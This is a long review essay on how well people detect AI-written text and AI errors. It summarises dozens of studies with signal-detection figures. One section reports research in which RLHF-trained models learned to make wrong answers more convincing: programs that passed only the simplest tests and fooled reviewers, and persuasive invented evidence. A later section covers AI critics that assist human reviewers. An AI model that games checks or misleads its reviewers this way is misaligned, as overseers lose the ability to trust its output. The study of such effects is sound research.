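Errors by people and by AI are probably not equally easy to spot, because they differ in kind. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied newspaper corrections and found characteristic human slips, such as wrong units and wrong kanji chosen from those that Japanese typing software offers for a given sound. They note that existing tests of AI errors don't concentrate on such slips. A reader may notice a wrong character at a glance but have to look up a statistic to discover that it was invented.

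Wording can affect whether people catch the same false claim. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), ten people labelled news items as factual or not. They caught 40.7% of false stories by human writers and 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of such stories. They caught only 24.2% when ChatGPT was told to make the stories more convincing, and 21.4% when it expanded a false claim into a whole story. The study used a 2023 model and tested deliberate deception rather than accidental errors. It also doesn't report how often people labelled true stories as false, so part of the drop may have occurred because people are more willing to accept well-written news.

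Suppose, using these figures, that readers in the model catch 40.7% of human errors and 24.2% of AI errors. With the other values for older AI, balanced accuracy is 63%, compared with 67% if readers caught 40.7% of both. So a decline in readers' ability to spot AI errors lowers authorship detection, but only by a few points. With the values for newer AI, the same decline lowers balanced accuracy from 50% to 49%, and an experiment would need thousands of judgments to detect such a small difference.

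Style can also affect error detection directly, which the model leaves out. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026) compared true and false news in Portuguese. False stories by people tended to be informal, while AI wrote in a formal, polished style whether the story was true or false. A fake-news classifier trained on human writing missed 4 of 103 false stories by people and 36 of 103 by AI. Readers who treat sloppy prose as a warning sign could have the same difficulty, though the test involved only software.

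Another assumption is that readers always take an error as a sign of AI. One interrogator in Jones and Bergen's study judged a witness to be human because the witness had made an error. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, some participants attributed bad grammar to poor AI and others to fallible people. For readers who take errors as a sign of a human author, s has the opposite effect. When AI texts contain more errors than human ones, finding more of those errors makes these readers worse at detecting authorship.

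The two cues are also not necessarily independent. A reader who already suspects that an AI wrote the text may check the facts more carefully and find more errors. That reader would have answered "AI" anyway, so error detection could improve considerably without any change in authorship detection.

### Other causes of the same decline

Authorship scores can also fall because readers become more willing to answer "human". Suppose half the texts are by AI, and an unbiased reader with a d′ of 1.4 starts to demand much stronger evidence before answering "AI" (a c of 1.5). The reader's accuracy drops from 76% to 60% with no loss of sensitivity. Such a shift needn't affect how readily the reader calls a claim false.

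Participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) favored the answer "human". They called human posts "human" three times as often as "AI" (144 judgments to 48), but split almost evenly on posts that AI had altered (275 to 276). Excluding "don't know" answers, these counts give a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.3. Participants also called 10.6% of the AI-altered posts "definitely human", but only 5.1% of the human posts "definitely AI".

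Bias doesn't explain the decline that Williams and colleagues found, but it can distort comparisons between studies that report only how often AI text passes as human. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which telling people that a text might be by AI reduced their trust in it but didn't significantly raise their detection accuracy.

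Human writing may be changing too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) identified words that GPT-4.1 uses more often than people do when continuing the same texts. These words have become more common in real news, while comparable words that the model doesn't overuse have not. Part of the rise may come from newsrooms publishing AI text rather than from journalists writing differently. But the paper cites studies that found similar shifts in spoken language, which suggests that people are picking up some of the vocabulary themselves.

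*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with a language model produced texts more alike in style, even when the models came from different companies. Students who struggle with writing are more likely to adopt the AI's text wholesale, while those who enjoy writing tend to add their own thinking.

In the model, this kind of change raises t₀. If t₀ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, making human writing as suspicious in style as older AI writing, balanced accuracy falls from 68% to 59%. The AI texts haven't changed, and readers find errors in them just as well as before. Even experienced readers can misjudge human writing because of its style. When those in the study by Russell and colleagues mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words such as "delve" or "crucial".

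Better AI writing can push authorship detection in either direction, depending on what readers expect of a machine. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of human and AI texts. They found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This tendency was weaker among participants who received feedback on their answers. Dibia cites a poetry experiment in which readers rated AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty and identified the authorship of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. In the model, accuracy can fall below 50% when t is smaller than t₀, because readers find the machine's style less suspicious than a person's.

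Other readers treat the same polish as evidence of a machine. According to Russell and colleagues, people with little experience of chatbots believed that humans write more grammatically than AI, while experienced readers knew that humans make more mistakes. The two groups therefore draw opposite conclusions from a flawless paragraph. Yuan and colleagues found similar inconsistency in AI detectors, where coherence appeared as a reason for both "human" and "machine" verdicts.

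A more capable model may thus be easier to recognise, as in the moral Turing test. In the LinkedIn study, readers recognised AI involvement in 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model. They also rated the Claude posts as more trustworthy.

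## Studies that measured both judgements

If the model is right, readers can fail at authorship detection and still be good at finding errors. Asking the same people both questions about the same texts tests this directly. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, did this with tweets. They chose 11 subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccines and autism, 5G and COVID-19, and the flat Earth. For each subject, they took five true and five false tweets from Twitter users and had GPT-3 write five more of each, for a total of 220. In late 2022, 697 people who had answered Facebook adverts each saw one tweet per subject. They said whether each tweet was accurate and whether a real person or an AI had written it.

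| Tweets | Right about truth | Right about authorship |
|---|---|---|
| False, by people | 92% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |
| True, by people | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |

Participants recognised about nine in ten false tweets, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them, but identified authorship correctly only half the time. They judged 63% of the tweets by people to be human-written, and the same share of those by GPT-3.

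The next table converts these scores to d′. The first two rows show how well participants detected false tweets, and the third shows how well they detected AI tweets. The values are approximate because they come from average scores, not from each participant's rates.

| Judgment | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GPT-3 tweet false? | 89% | 16% | 2.2 | −0.1 |
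| Is this human tweet false? | 92% | 28% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Did an AI write this tweet? | 37% | 37% | 0 | 0.3 |

The same people, reading the same tweets, were good at telling true from false but could not tell AI from human writing. They were no worse at judging truth when GPT-3 had written the tweet. Readers believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than people's (11% against 8%) and its true tweets more often too (84% against 72%), which is what the paper's title refers to. Most of that difference arose because readers were more willing to believe GPT-3's tweets in general, so they accepted a few more false tweets and rejected many fewer true ones.

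Participants also seem to have noticed that recognising AI text was the harder task. Before they learned their scores, their average confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49 out of 5, while their confidence in recognising AI text fell from 2.69 to 1.70. When the researchers used GPT-3 as a judge, it could similarly tell true tweets from false ones, with a d′ of about 1.6, but couldn't tell which tweets were written by an AI.

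The study's design made this split more likely because half of each author's tweets were false, so spotting a falsehood couldn't help anyone identify the author. In the model's terms, e and e₀ were equal. Some participants may have used falsehood as a cue anyway, since participants overall answered "AI" for 40% of the false tweets and 33–34% of the true ones. These rates hardly differed between tweets by people and tweets by GPT-3.

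The experiment shows that people can detect errors well even when they can't detect AI authorship, but it was an easy test of error detection. It covered questions most adults have already heard the answer to, such as whether the Earth is flat. Spitale and colleagues left out debatable claims and kept only tweets that two of them agreed were true or false. GPT-3 wrote its false tweets on request, and a model's accidental errors may be less obvious. Participants also knew they were looking for disinformation, while people reading a news feed or a report usually aren't looking for it. The experiment tested only one old model, so it can't show a trend across models.

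### Harder subjects

People find truth much harder to judge when they can't rely on common knowledge. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Four were true and four were false, and AI had produced two of each, with people producing the rest. Participants rated 57% of the true headlines and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

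Readers distinguished true headlines from false ones almost equally well whether people or AI had produced them. In countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine, true headlines scored 0.43 points higher than false ones on a four-point scale when people had produced them, and 0.45 points higher when AI had. Stefkovics and Gere also write that people did not differentiate between human and AI news, but they asked only about truth and willingness to share, not about authorship. Their data show that readers found the two sources about equally credible, which could be the case even if readers had recognised every AI headline.

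Medical advice is even harder to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the operation might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between these answers.

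Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers selected 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers, along with 30 replies by doctors. In the first experiment, 98 people read ten answers each and guessed who had written them. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' replies, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, so d′ was close to zero. Their average confidence was nevertheless about 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

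In the second experiment, 96 other people judged whether each answer was valid, without knowing its source. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, but only 81% of the doctors' replies. If rejecting a low-accuracy AI answer counts as a hit and rejecting a high-accuracy one as a false alarm, the hit rate is 13% and the false alarm rate 5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4. Participants could hardly tell the better AI answers from the worse ones and accepted nearly all of them.

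However, "low accuracy" is a broader label than "wrong", because it covered any answer for which most of the four physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse. The physicians may also have been too strict. In a follow-up, three of the four rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' replies when they knew which were which, while six other physicians who didn't know found no significant difference. If some of the low-accuracy answers were acceptable, participants were right to accept them, and 0.5 understates how well they detected errors.

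GPT-3 wrote the AI texts in both the tweet and the medical experiments, and readers in both identified authorship no better than chance. But d′ for errors was about 2.2 for the tweets and about 0.5 for the medical answers. Readers of the medical answers did poorly at both judgements, while the tweet results show that people can detect errors well even when they can't detect AI authorship. Readers' prior knowledge of the subject is a more likely explanation for the gap than their ability to detect authorship, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how clearly wrong the flawed texts were.

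### Recognising the author and missing the error

Programmers in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) were good at detecting AI authorship but worse at finding errors. Twelve of them compared pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. In each pair, a person had written one answer and ChatGPT the other, and both appeared in the same font and layout. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions in the pool. Participants could search the web and run the code, but could not consult ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes.

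Participants picked out ChatGPT's answer 80.75% of the time. Choosing between two texts side by side is easier than judging one alone, so d′ here is √2 × z(share correct), or about 1.2. But they identified only 60.66% of the incorrect answers. The results don't include how often they rejected correct answers, so d′ for errors can't be calculated. To match their d′ for authorship, they would have had to reject no more than about 18% of correct answers.

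In interviews, ten of the 12 said they had recognised ChatGPT by its language, such as its formality, and seven mentioned length. Five mentioned odd or impossible errors, so they used the same cue to judge both authorship and correctness. Seven said that clear, logical explanations had led them to accept a wrong answer, so the formal, well-organised prose that helped identify ChatGPT also made its mistakes more convincing.

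The study is small and the model is old, but its result fits the one from Hannover, where readers recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers and still disagreed about which contained errors. If readers can be good at detecting AI authorship and still miss many errors, restoring authorship detection to its former level wouldn't by itself restore error detection.

### One scale or two

In many studies of AI-written news, participants judge only whether an item is "real" or "fake". This mixes the two judgements, because "fake" can mean false or machine-written. If an AI rewrites a true story and a reader calls it fake, the reader may have recognised that an AI wrote it, or may have wrongly decided that the story was false.

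*MiRAGeNews* (2024) combined the two judgements into one. Participants judged whether a news image was AI-generated and whether its caption made them suspect fake news, and an item counted as "generated" if either looked suspicious. By majority vote, participants were right about 97% of the real items and 45.8% of the generated ones, but these figures don't show whether they missed signs of AI generation or signs of a false story.

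The choice of texts can also mix the two judgements. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) compared true news about South Africa with false news written by GPT-4o, so a reader could answer correctly by noticing either that a story was false or that a machine had written it. South African participants did better than others on the true stories and worse on the false ones. The researchers attributed this to greater trust, which is a difference in bias rather than sensitivity.

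In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had readers on their website rate short news texts on two separate sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The texts came from news outlets, collections of known misinformation and six language models, including GPT-4o and three small models that anyone can download. Across 2,318 judgments, readers gave human and machine texts similar scores on the first slider, and each model's average was close to the middle of the scale.

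The study also provides some evidence that the two judgements depend on a shared skill. Participants who said they were more familiar with fake news judged both source (r = 0.35) and authenticity (r = 0.29) more accurately. If familiarity with fake news improves both judgements, a fall in one might be a sign of a fall in the other.

But these are correlations with familiarity, not between the two kinds of accuracy. Alone, they are consistent with a correlation between the two accuracies of anywhere from about −0.8 to almost 1. If familiarity were the only link between them, that correlation would be 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.10.

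A more serious problem is that machines had written about 98% of the texts, so a participant who answered "machine" every time would have been right about 98% of the time. People who know a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. That alone would raise their accuracy about source, and about authenticity too if most of the texts were false, so their apparent skill at both judgements could be a bias. Loth and colleagues did find that participants fell into two groups, "Skeptics" who gave low scores to everything and "Believers" who gave high ones.

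The comparison between human and machine writing is also weak because there were so few human texts. Two per cent of 2,318 judgments is about 46, too few to rule out a modest difference. The reported numbers also conflict. If all 1,054 participants had rated at least five texts, as the paper states, there would be at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

The authenticity slider also doesn't show that people fail to notice false news. The scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely, but readers who gave every true story 100 and every false one 0 would produce the same overlap if human and machine texts were true equally often. To measure error detection, the researchers would have to compare the scores of true and false texts.

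*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* reports a study of both judgements, and its results are evidence against the idea that they rely on the same skill. Each of 99 Polish students read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4, and then guessed whether it was between two people or between a person and an AI. One dialogue was accurate, one claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one claimed that muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign nerves. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 for credibility on average, compared with 3.73 and 3.36 for the other two.

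The students' guesses about the source were unrelated to these ratings. Those who thought an AI was involved gave an average of 4.11, and those who thought both speakers were human gave 4.18. Intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one's own views may be wrong, was associated with lower ratings for the two unscientific dialogues (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but not for the accurate one (−0.04), and it didn't predict which students recognised the AI.

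We would expect a trait to help with one judgment and not the other if the two draw on different abilities. However, each version had only one dialogue and 33 readers. None of the dialogues was written by people, so the 61.6% of students who correctly answered "AI" may just have been inclined to give that answer.

### From unrecognised authors to errors "harder to spot"

Some research from soon after GPT-3's release moves from authorship to errors. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to read five stories, news articles or recipes each and say whether a person or a machine had written them. Workers who saw GPT-2 and human texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3 and human texts were right 49.9% of the time. The GPT-3 group answered "human" about two thirds of the time.

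The researchers sorted the reasons in 150 of the workers' comments. Of these reasons, 47% were about form, such as spelling and tone, and 25% were about content. They then gave new workers three practice texts with the correct answers and explanations. Content made up 50% of these workers' reasons, but their accuracy in identifying authorship reached only 55%. Readers can thus pay much more attention to content and become only slightly better at recognising a text's author.

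Clark and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find errors, but they warned that a superficial reading may miss content errors, which had become more typical of language models than clumsy sentences.

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked about errors directly in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* In their abstract, they infer from Clark's finding that crowds could no longer recognise GPT-3's writing that errors are becoming "ever subtler and harder to spot". The results of their experiment, Scarecrow, are more complicated.

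Crowd workers first took a paid training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on its exercises. They then marked problems in single paragraphs of news, written by people, by two sizes of GPT-2, by GPT-3 or by Grover, a model that its developers had trained on news. Ten workers read each paragraph without knowing who had written it. In 1,300 paragraphs they marked more than 41,000 passages and sorted them into ten types, which followed different trends:

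| Type of problem | How often workers marked it |
|---|---|
| False facts, breaches of common sense, incoherence | Less often in larger models, least in human text |
| Bad arithmetic, grammar, straying from the prompt | No further improvement with GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction, repetition | More often in some larger models, then less in human text |
| Jargon, claims a reader would have to look up | Most often in human text |

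The smallest model contradicted itself less than some larger ones, probably because its text was so incoherent that it made few claims to contradict. The settings for generating text also affected how many errors were marked. With the worst settings, GPT-3 received more error marks than the larger GPT-2 model, and with the best, it received about as few as human journalists. Some of these trends rise while others fall, so a single figure for authorship detection can't represent them all.

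The marks also can't show whether errors had become harder to spot, because they depend on two things at once:

marks = errors × catch rate + false alarms

A reader who catches 20% of ten errors correctly marks two, and so does a reader who catches 50% of four errors. A fall in correct marks from one model to the next could mean that errors became rarer, harder to see, or both.

In Scarecrow, a single worker marked 35% of the words that the other nine had between them marked as repetition, 14% of those marked as bad arithmetic and only 3% of those marked as false facts. Some of the others' marks were mistaken, so these aren't true detection rates. But they suggest that a reader is much more likely to notice repetition, which is a style cue, than a false fact.

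One of the researchers also checked 160 marks, half from human articles and half from text GPT-3 generated with the best settings. After weighting by how common each type of mark was, about 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text pointed to real errors, compared with 9% of those on human text. The two kinds of text had received similar numbers of marks, but GPT-3's had many more real errors.

Dou and colleagues conclude that people have more difficulty spotting errors in better text. The percentages alone don't establish this. Suppose a reader catches 30% of errors and wrongly marks 2% of sound phrases. If 6% of phrases contain an error, 49% of the reader's marks are correct. If only 0.6% do, 8% are correct, although the reader is just as good at spotting errors. Rarer errors may not be the whole explanation, since this reader would also make fewer marks on the better text, while the workers marked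 both about equally often. Some of the marks on human articles, which the researcher set aside, were on stray links and adverts from the web pages.

The check covered only passages that workers had marked, so the number of errors that all ten workers missed is unknown. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of the errors workers caught in either kind of text.

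## Direct measurements of how well people find AI errors

Some researchers plant errors and measure how often people catch them. Others give a model questions with known answers, such as reading tests and programming exercises, and ask people to judge its answers. In most of the studies below, people knew that an AI had written the material, so differences in their ability to detect AI authorship cannot explain why they caught fewer errors in one set of answers than in another.

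### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Developers want correct answers, but people can reward only what looks correct to them, so training may make wrong answers more convincing.

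*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people find AI errors in two tasks. In the reading task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote solutions to exercises, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each solution worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts. They saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

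| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval by judges of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Reading | Predicted preference of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

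The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's abstract are in percentage points, and the relative increases are much larger. The catch rate, which is 100% minus the approval rate, fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading condition and from 70% to 52% in programming. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each pair of rates covers the same questions.

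Reviewers became more lenient, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, also fell. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and reviewers' mistakes by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Approving more correct programs would have reduced mistakes, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading condition, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

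Programming reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The programming task shows most clearly how training can make errors harder to find. Reviewers in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each exercise. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program satisfied the reviewer but passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to locate.

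The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so reviewers had to rely on their tests even more. In the reading task, before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made the error obvious. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and reviewers found its invented evidence more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

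The reading experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories off after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

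Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward model. They tested only one of the three conditions and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers.

The programming experiment had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the exercise descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect in programming. Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often cuts texts off, and that a reward model that doesn't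 see the story imitates reviewers who have no time to check a long text.

This dispute is about how often ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, and its outcome does not change the human measurements. The same group of reviewers, who knew that every answer came from a model, caught far fewer errors after the model changed. Error detection can therefore decline sharply for reasons unrelated to recognising AI authorship.

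### Hard questions and plausible answers

Wen and colleagues compared two versions of the same small model. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions on geography and science, and did everyday tasks such as changing the times in a conference schedule.

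To measure difficulty, the researchers asked people how likely a typical person would be to fail each kind of question, and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate survey, participants from Prolific, mostly without expert knowledge, checked the models' answers. They could label an answer correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model hadn't really answered), or say they were unsure.

The models made more errors on harder questions, so careful reviewers should have rejected more of those answers. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject the answers to them more often. Zhou and colleagues plot the share of wrong answers that people accepted against question difficulty for each task, but give no overall percentage. They considered that share low enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams.

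The exception for anagrams makes sense because checking an anagram is much easier than solving it. Someone who can't unscramble "ngiotuq" can still confirm in seconds that "quoting" uses the same letters. But a reviewer checking a model's answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, has to know or look up the distances and populations. The catch rate depends on how hard an answer is to verify as well as on how well the model writes.

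Zhou and colleagues also found that models differed in how they failed, which affects how many errors people miss. Early models often gave obviously useless replies that didn't answer the question. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

In an invented example, an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, fails to answer 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 76 right and 24 wrong. If people catch half of each model's wrong answers, they miss 5 errors from the older model and 12 from the newer one. More errors go unnoticed with the newer model, even though it answers more questions correctly and people are just as good at finding its errors.

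All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as many current systems do. Their main results on human checking compare levels of difficulty rather than models, so they don't show whether errors by later models were harder to find.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested experts on the output of a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's AI system, EduPanel, uses the model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

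The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that some errors were deliberate. They counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the changed score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, much like Reviewer B in the first section, who seldom objected. Part of this reluctance comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted an error as missed when an expert had doubts and chose the middle rating.

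Larger errors were easier to find. The experts caught 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. In a four-point error, the AI gave the best possible score where it had originally given the worst, or the reverse. The experts caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of scores that were too harsh.

Ordinary errors may be harder to find than these. Dong and colleagues started with 34 planted errors and excluded eight, because people couldn't verify them from the video alone or because the experts' scores were inconclusive. The remaining 26 are therefore only errors that a careful viewer had a fair chance of finding. In one video, EduPanel detected that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it without help, although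 one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The standard for which scores were right is also somewhat doubtful, because a single researcher set it after reading the experts' scores and the AI's comments, and the experts' independent scores agreed only moderately. But when Dong and colleagues used various averages of the experts' scores as the standard instead, the overall ability to separate planted errors from sound scores hardly changed.

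Experts who noticed an error often left their own score unchanged. The experts revised their score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was about right. Making no change was often correct in this study, because an expert who ignored a wrong AI score kept their own independent one. But in many workplaces the AI's output takes effect unless somebody objects, so noticing an error without objecting has the same effect as missing it.

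### Errors of omission

The type of error matters as well as its size. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a moral situation and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Each worker saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

The researchers started with reasoning that two people and two AI models had checked for errors. To create flawed versions, they removed an important step from it, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. The d′ values in the table compare each type of flawed reasoning with the sound reasoning.

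| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| With an invention | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented object, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. Some readers may also have noticed a missing step but not considered it an error because they thought it was too obvious to need stating. The catch rate for omissions would then understate how many they noticed.

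Omissions were also the most common type of error in real AI reasoning, ahead of contradictions and inventions. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge unaltered output from six models, including GPT-5.2 itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two people checked a sample of its judgments. Omissions appeared in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning. A test that plants mostly contradictions and false facts could therefore overstate how well reviewers would do in practice.

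People who missed an error agreed with the AI's verdict about as much as people who saw sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 out of 7 compared with 4.21. People who reported an error in flawed reasoning averaged 3.30. This doesn't show that missing the error caused the agreement, because people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically.

People reported errors less often when the AI expressed the same reasoning more confidently. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when it used hedges such as "might" and "possibly", and in 40.5% when it used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt". These averages include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the difference may come from people being less willing to object to anything that sounds confident, rather than being worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Either way, readers would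 miss more errors if a model adopted a more confident style.

### Help from AI critics

Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more errors by giving them a second AI that looks for problems. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked some people to write summaries with a flaw that would be hard to find, then asked others to find as many problems in the summaries as they could, with no time limit. The reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms by an AI model.

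The help also led to more invalid criticisms. Unaided reviewers made an average of 0.62 valid criticisms per summary and aided reviewers made 0.96, but the share of criticisms that were valid was slightly over 70% in both groups. The number of invalid criticisms therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Finding more errors can still be an improvement even with more invalid criticisms, but someone has to spend time sorting them from the valid ones.

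Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code instead of summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to find bugs, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

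Experience in a programming language may not be enough to find a bug. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". This looks right and works on ordinary examples, but files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out the problem. McAleese and colleagues thought that the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialised knowledge or because the bugs were very hard to find.

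CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Programmers who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than programmers alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that human raters had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person rated "flawless" answers without the AI's help. The two groups of answers aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the AI reported a problem.

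AI critics in 2026 are much stronger, but they vary widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 errors planted in research papers, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested critics on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The best systems caught 82% of the general problems planted in the astrophysics papers and 84% of those in the machine-learning papers, while two critics built for machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of errors in either field.

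These are catch rates, so a system could raise its score by objecting more often. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. In the AI half of the study by Park and colleagues, an AI told to look for errors in general caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning. When given a list of possible error types, it caught 79% of omissions and still wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. The d′ values, which measure how well the AI separated flawed from sound reasoning, were 0.3, 1.6 and 1.3, so it did this best with the list of error types.

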